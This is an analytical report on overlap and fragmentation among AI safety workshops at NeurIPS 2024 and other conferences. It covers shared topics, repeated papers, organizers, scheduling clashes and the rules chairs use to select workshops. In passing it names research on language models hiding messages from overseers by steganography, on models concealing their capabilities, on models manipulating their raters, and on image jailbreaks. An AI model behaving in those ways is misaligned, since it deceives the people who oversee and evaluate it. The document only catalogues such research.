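The organizers published very different amounts of detail. SoLaR, Safe Generative AI and Multimodal had full lists of topics. The entries for Red Teaming GenAI (2024) come from the aims on its website. The 2024 abstract for Pluralistic Alignment mentions little besides conflicting values, so the grid uses the longer list that the workshop published for 2026. The short Agents abstract describes a kind of system and lists no risks. The entries for Evaluating Evaluations come from the titles on its accepted papers page, which probably gives it a few more topics than a call for papers would have.

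The topic overlap between two workshops is the number of topics both named divided by the number at least one named. Red Teaming GenAI and Safe Generative AI shared five of the seven topics they named between them, an overlap of 71 per cent. SoLaR and Safe Generative AI had an overlap of 75 per cent, because SoLaR's call covered every topic in the grid that Safe Generative AI's did. Pluralistic Alignment was the only workshop to name conflicting values, and it shared no more than a third of its topics with any other workshop.

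These percentages depend on small decisions. Red Teaming GenAI's organizers wrote about "generative models" without mentioning images. If that phrase counted as naming images, the workshop's overlap with Safe Generative AI would rise to 86 per cent. The zeros for Agents are even less reliable. Agents can leak private data or be jailbroken, so papers on either subject would have suited the workshop even though its abstract mentions neither.

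### Evaluating Evaluations

By this measure, Evaluating Evaluations overlapped with the safety workshops about as much as they overlapped with one another. It shared 57 per cent of its topics with Multimodal, 56 per cent with SoLaR, and 50 per cent each with Red Teaming GenAI and Safe Generative AI. The grid alone does not show that it belongs in the wide count.

The titles of the 29 papers at Evaluating Evaluations show a difference in approach that the grid does not show. A typical paper at Red Teaming GenAI measured how often an attack succeeded, while many at Evaluating Evaluations examined whether such measurements are meaningful. One examined whether the ETHICS benchmark is about ethics, another criticized a well-known cybersecurity test, and a third looked for statistical bias in benchmarks meant to detect bias. Hanna Wallach and 19 co-authors described evaluating generative AI as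 a social science measurement problem.

Only one of the 29 papers, a study of text-to-image models and artists' copyright, clearly also appeared at one of the six narrow-count workshops. Multimodal listed it with the same authors, Mazda Moayeri and six others. More of the researchers overlapped, though usually with different work. Seven members of Wallach's team also had a red-teaming paper at Safe Generative AI. Dawn Song and Bo Li, who helped organize Agents, co-wrote a safety benchmark that had a talk at Evaluating Evaluations.

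### Organizers and speakers

The six narrow-count workshops had 49 organizer positions, held by 47 people. Maarten Sap helped organize both SoLaR and Pluralistic Alignment, and Bo Li helped organize both Agents and Red Teaming GenAI. In each case, the two workshops were on the same day. Li was on the Red Teaming GenAI panel from 11.20 a.m. until noon, while Agents was in session.

Three other people connected workshops by speaking at one and organizing another:

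- Yoshua Bengio, an organizer of Safe Generative AI, was on SoLaR's panel the day before. He was also an organizer of NeuroAI, a workshop on neuroscience that met on the same day as SoLaR.
- Krueger, an organizer of SoLaR, gave an invited talk at Agents.
- Dawn Song, an organizer of Agents, spoke at Safe Generative AI on the same Sunday.

These five people linked five of the 15 possible pairs of workshops. SoLaR and Agents each belong to three of those five pairs. The programmes show no such link for Multimodal, but NeurIPS's *Workshop on Responsibly Building Next Generation of Multimodal Foundation Models* does not list its speakers, so there may have been one.

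The workshops are more closely connected through their authors than through their organizers and speakers. Niloofar Mireshghallah, an invited speaker at Red Teaming GenAI, co-wrote papers at that workshop and at SoLaR, Agents and Safe Generative AI. Her co-authors on the Agents paper included Sap and Liwei Jiang, both organizers of SoLaR. Yejin Choi, another SoLaR organizer, co-wrote three papers at Pluralistic Alignment. He He, who organized Pluralistic Alignment, co-wrote a SoLaR paper on capturing diverse preferences.

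The field has few senior researchers, and organizers want well-known speakers, so this overlap doesn't show that the workshops were redundant. Someone like Krueger, who spoke at one workshop and ran another, may also have helped each group learn what the other was doing. But two organizers had two workshops on the same day and could not have given either their full attention.

### Why one paper can appear at several workshops

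The rules that let authors reuse a workshop paper at a conference also let them take it to several workshops at once. SoLaR's rule against scientific papers from archival venues did not exclude papers from other NeurIPS workshops. Its organizers also allowed submissions of papers under review at the main NeurIPS conference or ICLR.

Safe Generative AI had a stricter rule. Its organizers welcomed papers under review elsewhere but refused any that had been "previously published or accepted for publication at any venue". SoLaR closed submissions on 14 September, and both workshops planned to announce decisions on 9 October. An author could therefore send a paper to both before either had accepted it, without breaking this rule.

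Multimodal had almost the same rule but planned to decide on 14 October, five days after SoLaR. A paper submitted to both could therefore have been accepted by SoLaR while still under review at Multimodal. This would have broken the rule if a non-archival workshop counted as publication, but the organizers did not say whether it did.

Sending a paper to a second workshop took little work. A five-page paper in the NeurIPS format met the length and formatting rules of SoLaR, Safe Generative AI and Red Teaming GenAI. The extra work fell mainly on reviewers. SoLaR promised at least two reviewers per paper, so a paper sent to four workshops with the same policy would have needed at least eight reviews.

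### How many papers were repeated

Repeated papers are hard to find by title alone because authors often changed the titles. Yohan Mathew and colleagues studied whether language models can hide messages to one another in ordinary text. Their work appeared as "Emergence of Steganography Between Large Language Models" at SoLaR, "Steganography in Large Language Models" at Red Teaming GenAI and "Hidden in Plain Text" at Safe Generative AI. The same six people were also on the Agents list.

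In the counts below, a match is clear if the titles indicate the same study, or if the same team appears at both workshops with the same first author. If the same team appears with a different first author and the titles don't show whether the study is the same, the match is doubtful, since the team may have written two papers. When a count is given as a range, only the higher figure includes doubtful matches.

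| Workshop | Papers | Also at another of the six | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 27 | 8–11 | 30–41% |
| Red Teaming GenAI | 38 | 11–12 | 29–32% |
| SoLaR | 71 | 16–18 | 23–25% |
| Multimodal | 28 | 5–6 | 18–21% |
| Safe Generative AI | about 170 | 16 | about 9% |
| Pluralistic Alignment | 42 | 1–2 | 2–5% |

Of the roughly 340 different papers at the six workshops, 26 to 29 (about 8 per cent) appeared at two or more. The true rate of repetition was higher, because this count leaves out the other 50 workshops at NeurIPS that year.

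PAL, a paper by Chen and colleagues on predicting the preferences of different users, was a poster at both Pluralistic Alignment and SoLaR. ML Anthology, an online catalogue of machine-learning papers, lists it under a third workshop, Adaptive Foundation Models, which was about models that keep learning and adapt to their users. PAL suited all three because it concerns disagreement between people, bears on whose preferences a model serves, and adapts to new users from a few examples. The table includes only the first two appearances.

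The steganography study and Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues' study of image jailbreaks that failed to transfer between models each appeared at four of the six workshops. Schaeffer's paper was at every workshop except Safe Generative AI and Pluralistic Alignment. It had a talk at Multimodal on Saturday morning and another at Red Teaming GenAI on Sunday morning, and SoLaR chose it as a spotlight. Samuel Brown and colleagues' test of whether AI agents can improve other agents was at SoLaR, Agents and Safe Generative AI.

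The next table sets the number of shared papers beside the share of topics for each pair.

| Pair | Topics in common | Papers in common | Same day |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoLaR and Safe Generative AI | 75% | 8 | No |
| Red Teaming GenAI and Safe Generative AI | 71% | 6 | Yes |
| Red Teaming GenAI and Multimodal | 57% | 2–3 | No |
| Safe Generative AI and Multimodal | 57% | 3–4 | No |
| SoLaR and Red Teaming GenAI | 56% | 4 | No |
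| SoLaR and Multimodal | 44% | 1 | Yes |
| SoLaR and Pluralistic Alignment | 33% | 1 | Yes |
| Red Teaming GenAI and Pluralistic Alignment | 25% | 0–1 | No |
| Safe Generative AI and Pluralistic Alignment | 25% | 0 | No |
| SoLaR and Agents | 13% | 7–10 | No |
| Agents and Red Teaming GenAI | 0% | 3 | Yes |
| Agents and Safe Generative AI | 0% | 2–3 | Yes |
| Agents and Multimodal | 0% | 1 | No |
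| Agents and Pluralistic Alignment | 0% | 0 | No |
| Multimodal and Pluralistic Alignment | 0% | 0 | Yes |

Workshops with more topics in common generally shared more papers, except in pairs that include Agents. The clearest exception is SoLaR and Agents, which shared more papers than their common topics would predict. These include all three papers that Teun van der Weij and Felix Hofstätter co-wrote for Agents, on models that hide what they can do, and a study of models that learn to manipulate the users who rate them. The papers are about deception and testing, which matter for both chatbots and agents. The Agents organizers evidently interpreted their subject more broadly than their abstract suggests.

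A paper accepted by two workshops is good evidence that the organizers of both considered it relevant, and in that sense the workshops drew on the same pool of work. It is weaker evidence that one workshop could have replaced the other. More than nine in ten papers appeared at only one of the six workshops, and researchers may have submitted the rest to more than one to reach different audiences. Someone studying image jailbreaks could have learned about attacks at Red Teaming GenAI and, at Multimodal, about how developers build image models.

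### Two days in December

NeurIPS scheduled three of the six workshops for Saturday 14 December and three for Sunday 15 December. It seems to have split the six additional workshops in the wide count the same way, since three are on its Saturday programme and the other three, including Evaluating Evaluations, are not.

| | Saturday 14 December | Sunday 15 December |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow count | SoLaR; Pluralistic Alignment; Multimodal | Agents; Red Teaming GenAI; Safe Generative AI |
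| Added by the wide count | New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning; Algorithmic Fairness; Attributing Model Behavior at Scale | Regulatable ML; Evaluating Evaluations; Interpretable AI |

All three narrow-count workshops on Saturday ran from about nine until after five. The three on Sunday ran similar hours, and the first to finish, Agents, ended its panel at 4.55 p.m., according to NeurIPS's *Panel Discussion and Reflection*. A person could therefore attend at most two of the six in full. Someone interested in whose values AI should serve had to choose between SoLaR and Pluralistic Alignment or divide the day between them.

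With six workshops over two days, at least six of the 15 pairs had to clash, and holding three workshops each day kept to that minimum. Of the ten possible even splits, the one used put the least similar workshops together, judged by the topic shares above. Pairs on the same day had an average of 25 per cent of their topics in common, compared with 34 per cent for pairs on different days. The next-best split was almost as good, so a small change to the grid could reverse their order. NeurIPS has not explained how it assigned the days, and the result may have been luck.

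The timetable looks worse when judged by shared papers. Red Teaming GenAI and Safe Generative AI had six papers in common and met at the same time on Sunday. Putting Agents, Safe Generative AI and Pluralistic Alignment on one day and the other three workshops on the other would have cut the number of clear matches between workshops on the same day from 13 to nine. But the schedulers could hardly have known this in advance, because they would have had to compare the accepted papers of six separately run workshops.

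Authors could not easily plan around clashes either. Safe Generative AI's call for papers gave the date only as "December 14 or 15". PAL, which has four authors, was in three Saturday workshops that all began between 8.30 and 9.15 a.m. Schaeffer's team had a talk at Multimodal at 10.45 that morning, and SoLaR's poster session started at 11. Sanmi Koyejo, one of the team's 16 members, was also an organizer of New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning, which was in session at the same time. A large team can split up, but a student who is the only author able to travel has to leave some posters unattended.

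### Sixty proposals on agentic AI

The NeurIPS figures cover only workshops the chairs had accepted. Salim and colleagues rejected strong proposals about language models partly to balance topics, so the 148 rejected proposals may have overlapped more than the 56 accepted ones. The best evidence about proposals comes from ICML in 2026.

Neu and Paquette found that many of the 60 or more proposals on agentic AI overlapped significantly in their titles, scope, objectives and invited speakers. They accepted only a handful, to leave room for other subjects. Outside a few extremely popular areas, proposals ranged very widely, from philosophy to wireless networking and finance, so the duplication was concentrated in the popular areas.

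Shared speakers were much rarer among the six NeurIPS workshops. No one named in their programmes gave an invited talk at more than one of them, though Bengio opened one workshop and joined the panel at another. Part of the difference probably comes from comparing proposals with accepted workshops. ICML's chairs wanted nearly all speakers confirmed when organizers applied, and they accepted about 18 per cent of proposals. A researcher who agreed to speak at five proposed workshops could expect fewer than one to be accepted, and would have about a 22 per cent chance of having to speak at two or more if the decisions were independent. The real chance was probably lower for proposals on the same topic, because the chairs compared these side by side. Popular speakers therefore have good reason to accept several invitations, even though this makes the proposals look alike.

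Neu and Paquette did not publish how many proposals shared a speaker, or say how similar a scope had to be to count as overlapping. Their account is a judgement by two people who read every proposal, so it can't be compared with the percentages for NeurIPS 2024. The final ICML list suggests that the workshops they accepted differed more than the proposals did. Agents in the Wild covered safety and security, Failure Modes in Agentic AI covered reproducing and fixing errors, and Statistical Frameworks for Uncertainty in Agentic Systems covered measuring an agent's uncertainty.

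## Selection rules and the question of fragmentation

At NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, several small workshops on neighbouring subjects have a better chance of acceptance than one large workshop covering all of them. The workshop chairs wrote their rules to encourage lively discussions and a varied programme, not to split up safety research.

### What chairs look for

In *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2023*, Lin, Lourentzou and colleagues wanted focused workshops, noting that many past proposals had seemed too broad and few too narrow. They warned organizers of recurring workshops that relying on past popularity tended to produce less inventive proposals. In that year's call, they asked applicants to plan for a medium-sized audience because they wanted debate. They based the list of common mistakes partly on a review of the 2019 workshops, so they did not write it with language-model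 safety in mind. According to NeurIPS, many applicants made the same mistakes again in 2023.

Chairs also ask applicants to show that their workshop is new. In 2023 the NeurIPS chairs asked what made a proposal "enticingly different" from the hundreds of workshops before it. In *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues changed this to "substantively different" and asked for a comparison with recent workshops at other conferences too. In *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals*, Araujo, Dieng and colleagues asked how a proposal differed from earlier ICLR workshops and whether its topic would "break new ground, or reiterate past debates". These questions give applicants a reason to stress even small differences from earlier workshops. The organizers of Safe Generative AI did so in 2024 when they wrote that no workshop had focused on their topic for two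 years.

In its 2025 call, ICML advised that a topic as general as "AI Safety" would probably not distinguish a proposal from its competitors. It suggested something like "Uncertainty Representation under Distribution Shifts", which concerns how models represent uncertainty about unfamiliar data. It also told applicants to consider whether a dozen other teams would propose almost the same theme. ICML repeated the advice for 2026. Both calls also favoured first or second editions over long-running series, to make room for new people and themes.

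This preference may explain a difference between the 2026 programmes. The highest edition number in ICML's workshop titles is three. NeurIPS, whose chairs say that belonging to a series neither helps nor hurts, lists the sixth workshop on mathematical reasoning and the eighth on robot learning. The comparison is rough because some long-running series don't number their titles.

Broad proposals still succeed. SoLaR and Safe Generative AI had two of the widest calls for papers at NeurIPS 2024, and ICML accepted a 2026 workshop called "Trustworthy AI for Good", a title at least as general as "AI Safety".

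The way conferences allocate space gives researchers another reason to propose separate workshops, although no chair or organizer appears to have made this point. ICML gives each workshop one room and five free registrations, regardless of attendance. Three teams that each win a place get three rooms and 15 registrations, while a joint workshop would get one room and five registrations.

Merging proposals has also become harder. In 2023 the NeurIPS chairs would not force teams to merge, but they sometimes offered to pass a rejected proposal to the organizers of an accepted one, who could use some of its ideas. Gomez Rodriguez and colleagues left this offer out for 2025, and the 2026 chairs did not restore it. Araujo and colleagues kept it at ICLR, but they also limited each team to eight organizers, and ICLR asked teams not to add anyone after submitting, so two teams of five could not merge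 without losing people. The *Workshop organization guide* on McAllister's website recommends contacting the previous organizers before applying because, although "no one owns a topic", one joint proposal is easier than two competing ones.

### Limits on people and near-copies

Since 2025, chairs have tried to stop the same people and subjects from filling the programme. Sui and colleagues had reviewers score the ICLR 2025 proposals, then judged the best on eight further criteria, partly to avoid heavily recurring speakers and organizers. For 2026, the ICLR chairs also checked for heavily recurring topics and set numerical limits on people. NeurIPS introduced limits on organizers that year too and reported only five breaches.

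At ICML, Neu and Paquette grouped their shortlist by topic and compared similar proposals side by side. When proposals overlap in topic, NeurIPS's chairs say they may accept one or two, while ICLR's chairs choose only one.

| Limit | Where | What it can prevent | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight organizers per workshop | All three conferences, 2026 | Long lists of people who do little work | Extra helpers without the title of organizer |
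| Two proposals per organizer | ICLR and NeurIPS, 2026 | One person joining many proposals at a conference | The same person organizing at several conferences in a year |
| Two proposals per speaker | ICLR, 2026 | A few famous names in dozens of proposals | The same names at other conferences |
| No repeated invited talks | NeurIPS, 2025 and 2026 | The same talk in two rooms | An old talk under a new title, unless somebody notices |
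| Avoiding speakers and organizers who recur heavily | ICLR, 2025 | A programme built around a few people | Moderate repetition, because the chairs set no number |
| Comparing similar proposals side by side | ICML, 2026 | Near-copies in one year's programme | Overlap with workshops at ICLR or NeurIPS |

If the 2026 NeurIPS limits had applied to the six safety workshops of 2024, SoLaR, with twelve organizers, and Pluralistic Alignment, with nine, would have needed smaller teams. The limit on proposals would not have affected any of the accepted workshops. Maarten Sap and Bo Li each helped run two of the six, which the rule allows. The organizer limit may be easy to work around. The second Pluralistic Alignment workshop, at ICML in 2026, had nine organizers despite the limit of eight, perhaps because ICML lets teams recruit volunteers as well.

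Each conference applies its limits separately. Mohit Bansal, for example, is listed as an organizer of both ICML's *The 2nd Workshop on Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* and NeurIPS's ResponsibleFM, which met four months later in 2025. Even the 2026 rules would have allowed him to organize both.

### The case for specialization

Sui and colleagues said that doubling the number of ICLR workshops in 2025 left "more room for focused discourse". The *Workshop organization guide* argues more fully that a workshop on too broad a topic is too vague to rally people around and barely differs from the main conference, while one on too narrow a topic attracts too few people for a good discussion. It recommends choosing either a family of methods or an application, but not both.

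The same guide argues for including newcomers, on the grounds that new organizers are less likely to repeat old ideas and that a workshop talk helps a junior researcher's career more than a famous one's. ICML's chairs gave a similar reason for preferring early editions.

In 2019 The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, defended the growing size of NeurIPS, arguing that more posters, talks and topics help a conference inform people and give them new ideas. This argument also favours separate workshops, since they make the programme larger, but people benefit only from the sessions they can attend.

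The 2024 workshops support part of the case for small events. Red Teaming GenAI selected six of its 38 papers for talks, or 16 per cent, while Safe Generative AI selected nine of about 170, or 5 per cent. If all six safety workshops had merged, about 340 papers would have competed for one day's talks, and a visitor to a two-hour poster session could have spent about 20 seconds on each paper. At Pluralistic Alignment, which had 42 papers, the same visitor could have spent nearly three minutes on each.

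A NeurIPS rule for 2026 bars organizers from submitting papers to their own workshop, and also bars anyone with a personal conflict of interest, such as their students. This adds a practical reason to have more than one workshop on a subject, although the chairs don't give it as one. If eight senior safety researchers ran the only safety workshop, their students would have nowhere suitable to present at that conference.

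The argument about new organizers is weaker, because a series can bring in new people without changing its name. NeurIPS and ICLR both expect a returning workshop to include people who have not organized it before. Half of SoLaR's organizers were new in its second year, as were five of Pluralistic Alignment's nine.

Small workshops can also have too little disagreement. The *Workshop organization guide* praises a workshop on Bayesian deep learning, which applies probability theory to neural networks, for disturbing the "echo chamber" by inviting Yann LeCun to argue against the whole approach. In 2026, Pluralistic Alignment similarly invited Kasirzadeh, who had criticized much of the work in its field.

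### The case that the field is fragmented

No organizer or chair appears to have argued publicly that there are too many safety workshops. Those who mention fragmentation usually do so to justify holding another workshop. Zamzmi and colleagues made this part of the NeurIPS application, which requires applicants to explain, under the heading "Why now?", what could go wrong if the workshop does not take place. The chairs give fragmentation as an example.

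The organizers of a 2025 ICML workshop on memorization in foundation models were concerned that researchers in privacy, ethics and security studied the same problem separately. They wrote that this fragmentation "can lead to duplicated efforts despite shared goals" and proposed to bring the groups together. The organizers of the Technical AI Governance workshop made a similar complaint, and both workshops returned in 2026. A new workshop can connect groups that rarely meet, but it also gives each of them another event to follow.

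A stronger argument against the current arrangement would be that sessions clash, reviewers are overstretched, speakers repeat themselves and nobody sets a common agenda. This argument is inferred from timetables and programmes, and no organizer seems to have made it in full.

Workshops on related topics have clashed. On the Saturday of NeurIPS 2024, SoLaR scheduled a ten-minute talk on Schaeffer and colleagues' study of image jailbreaks at 10.40 a.m., and the multimodal workshop scheduled one on the same study at 10.45, so nobody could attend both in full. At ICML 2024, Next Generation of AI Safety and Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment also met on the same day, according to ICML. In 2025, ICLR held both of its clearly safety-focused workshops on 28 April, although it had two days available.

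Conferences could avoid some of these clashes without accepting fewer workshops. ICLR could have moved one of its two to 27 April.

### Reviewers and repeated talks

There is a shortage of reviewers for workshop proposals, but the number of safety workshops explains little of it. Reviewers handle proposals on every subject, and the total has multiplied. If NeurIPS had given each proposal only the minimum number of reviews, reviewers would have averaged about 3.9 reviews each in 2023 and 2.6 in 2026, partly because the minimum fell. At ICML in 2026, the two chairs did all the reviewing, and only one of them read each proposal in the first round.

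Reviewing work is proportional to the number of submissions, so splitting one workshop into three does not by itself add any. Authors add work when they send the same paper to several workshops. At the six 2024 workshops, these repeats added roughly a tenth to the reviewing of accepted papers. NeurIPS's rule against repeated talks does not apply to papers.

Large workshops may review papers less thoroughly than small ones. The *Workshop organization guide* warns that large workshops find it harder to keep review quality consistent. The organizers of Deep RL, the biggest NeurIPS workshop in 2019, were already reviewing submissions lightly and considered not reviewing them at all. A short review period, such as the four days at ResponsibleFM, can make reviews less thorough at any workshop, large or small.

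There is less evidence on repeated talks. Yoshua Bengio was due to open the invited talks at *Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI* in San Diego about a week after his keynote at ResponsibleFM. Peter Henderson, who had spoken at SoLaR the year before, was due to speak next. The same people recur, but it isn't clear whether they repeat material. Few people would have attended both of Bengio's talks, so a repeat would have done little harm.

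The *Workshop organization guide* warns that famous speakers may repeat themselves because they are too busy to prepare something new. It suggests inviting no more than one or two big names per workshop and never inviting the same speaker twice in a series. Organizers of a new workshop should also check who has recently spoken at related events and choose other people. This would reduce repetition between conferences, which the official limits don't cover.

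### A common agenda

Alignment researchers already have at least one general meeting outside the main conferences, FAR.AI's Alignment Workshops. Its organizers do not need to convince conference chairs that the subject is narrow or new. However, the topics in *Vienna Alignment Workshop* (2024) do not include fairness or social bias, so that meeting mainly served one of the two communities that SoLaR tried to bring together.

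NeurIPS asks applicants to name the problems they hope a workshop will help solve, but the figures it requires from returning workshops don't show whether anyone made progress on them. Asking for a short account of progress would give successive workshops more continuity and would suit chairs who don't want proposals to rely on popularity.

### Which workshops came back

A common agenda is also harder to maintain if workshops disappear after a year. The table tracks the eleven known safety workshops of 2024 in the narrow count.

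| Workshop | Conference in 2024 | Later edition |
|---|---|---|
| Secure and Trustworthy Large Language Models | ICLR | None found |
| Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models | ICLR | ICML 2025 |
| Next Generation of AI Safety | ICML | None found |
| TiFA | ICML | None found |
| Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment | ICML | ICML 2025 |
| SoLaR | NeurIPS | COLM 2025 |
| Pluralistic Alignment | NeurIPS | ICML 2026 |
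| Red Teaming GenAI | NeurIPS | None found |
| Safe Generative AI | NeurIPS | None found |
| Responsibly Building Multimodal Foundation Models | NeurIPS | None found |
| Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents | NeurIPS | None found |

Four of the eleven workshops returned under the same name. Only one of them, announced by Kleine Buening (2025), in *[CfP] ICML 2025 Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment*, returned to the same conference. The count of four could be slightly too low, since some of the other seven may have had a later edition at a smaller conference or elsewhere on ICML's 2025 programme.

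Most NeurIPS workshops do not return two years later. Of the 50 workshops on the 2024 list in Salim and colleagues that were outside the narrow safety count, only eight, or 16 per cent, have a recognizable successor on the 2026 NeurIPS list. These include long-running series on optimization, climate change and mathematical reasoning, as well as the workshop on data attribution from the wide count. None of the six safety workshops is on the 2026 list. If each had an independent 16 per cent chance of returning, there would be about a 35 per cent chance that none would. Their absence is therefore weak evidence that safety workshops are unusually short-lived.

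At least 21 of the 58 NeurIPS workshops in 2023 (36 per cent), including SoLaR, had a recognizable successor in 2024.

A workshop series can also continue by moving to another conference. The sixth Robot Learning workshop was at NeurIPS in 2023, the seventh at ICLR in 2025, and the eighth is due at NeurIPS in 2026. Three of the four safety workshops that returned also changed conferences. In 2023, the NeurIPS chairs predicted that teams would revise many of the rejected proposals and take them to other machine-learning conferences. However, people who can afford to attend only one conference a year may lose touch with a series that moves.

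Sometimes a largely new team takes over an earlier workshop's subject under another title. ResponsibleFM followed SoLaR in this way, and Agents in the Wild followed Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents. For ICML 2026, Neu and Paquette had to choose between teams that wanted to run their workshops again and new teams with the same topics, and they decided case by case.

A new team can build on earlier workshops. The *Workshop organization guide* suggests recruiting authors and reviewers from past workshops on the subject as reviewers, and the lists of accepted papers are usually public. The new team is more likely to lack unpublished knowledge, such as which sessions worked, how many people came and which disagreements were left unresolved.

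The reasons the other seven workshops lapsed are unknown. Their organizers may have reapplied and been rejected, or may not have reapplied. Even popular workshops can be rejected. According to the same guide, the chairs of NeurIPS 2020 rejected the Bayesian deep learning workshop, then the conference's second largest, because they thought it was too similar to the 2019 edition.
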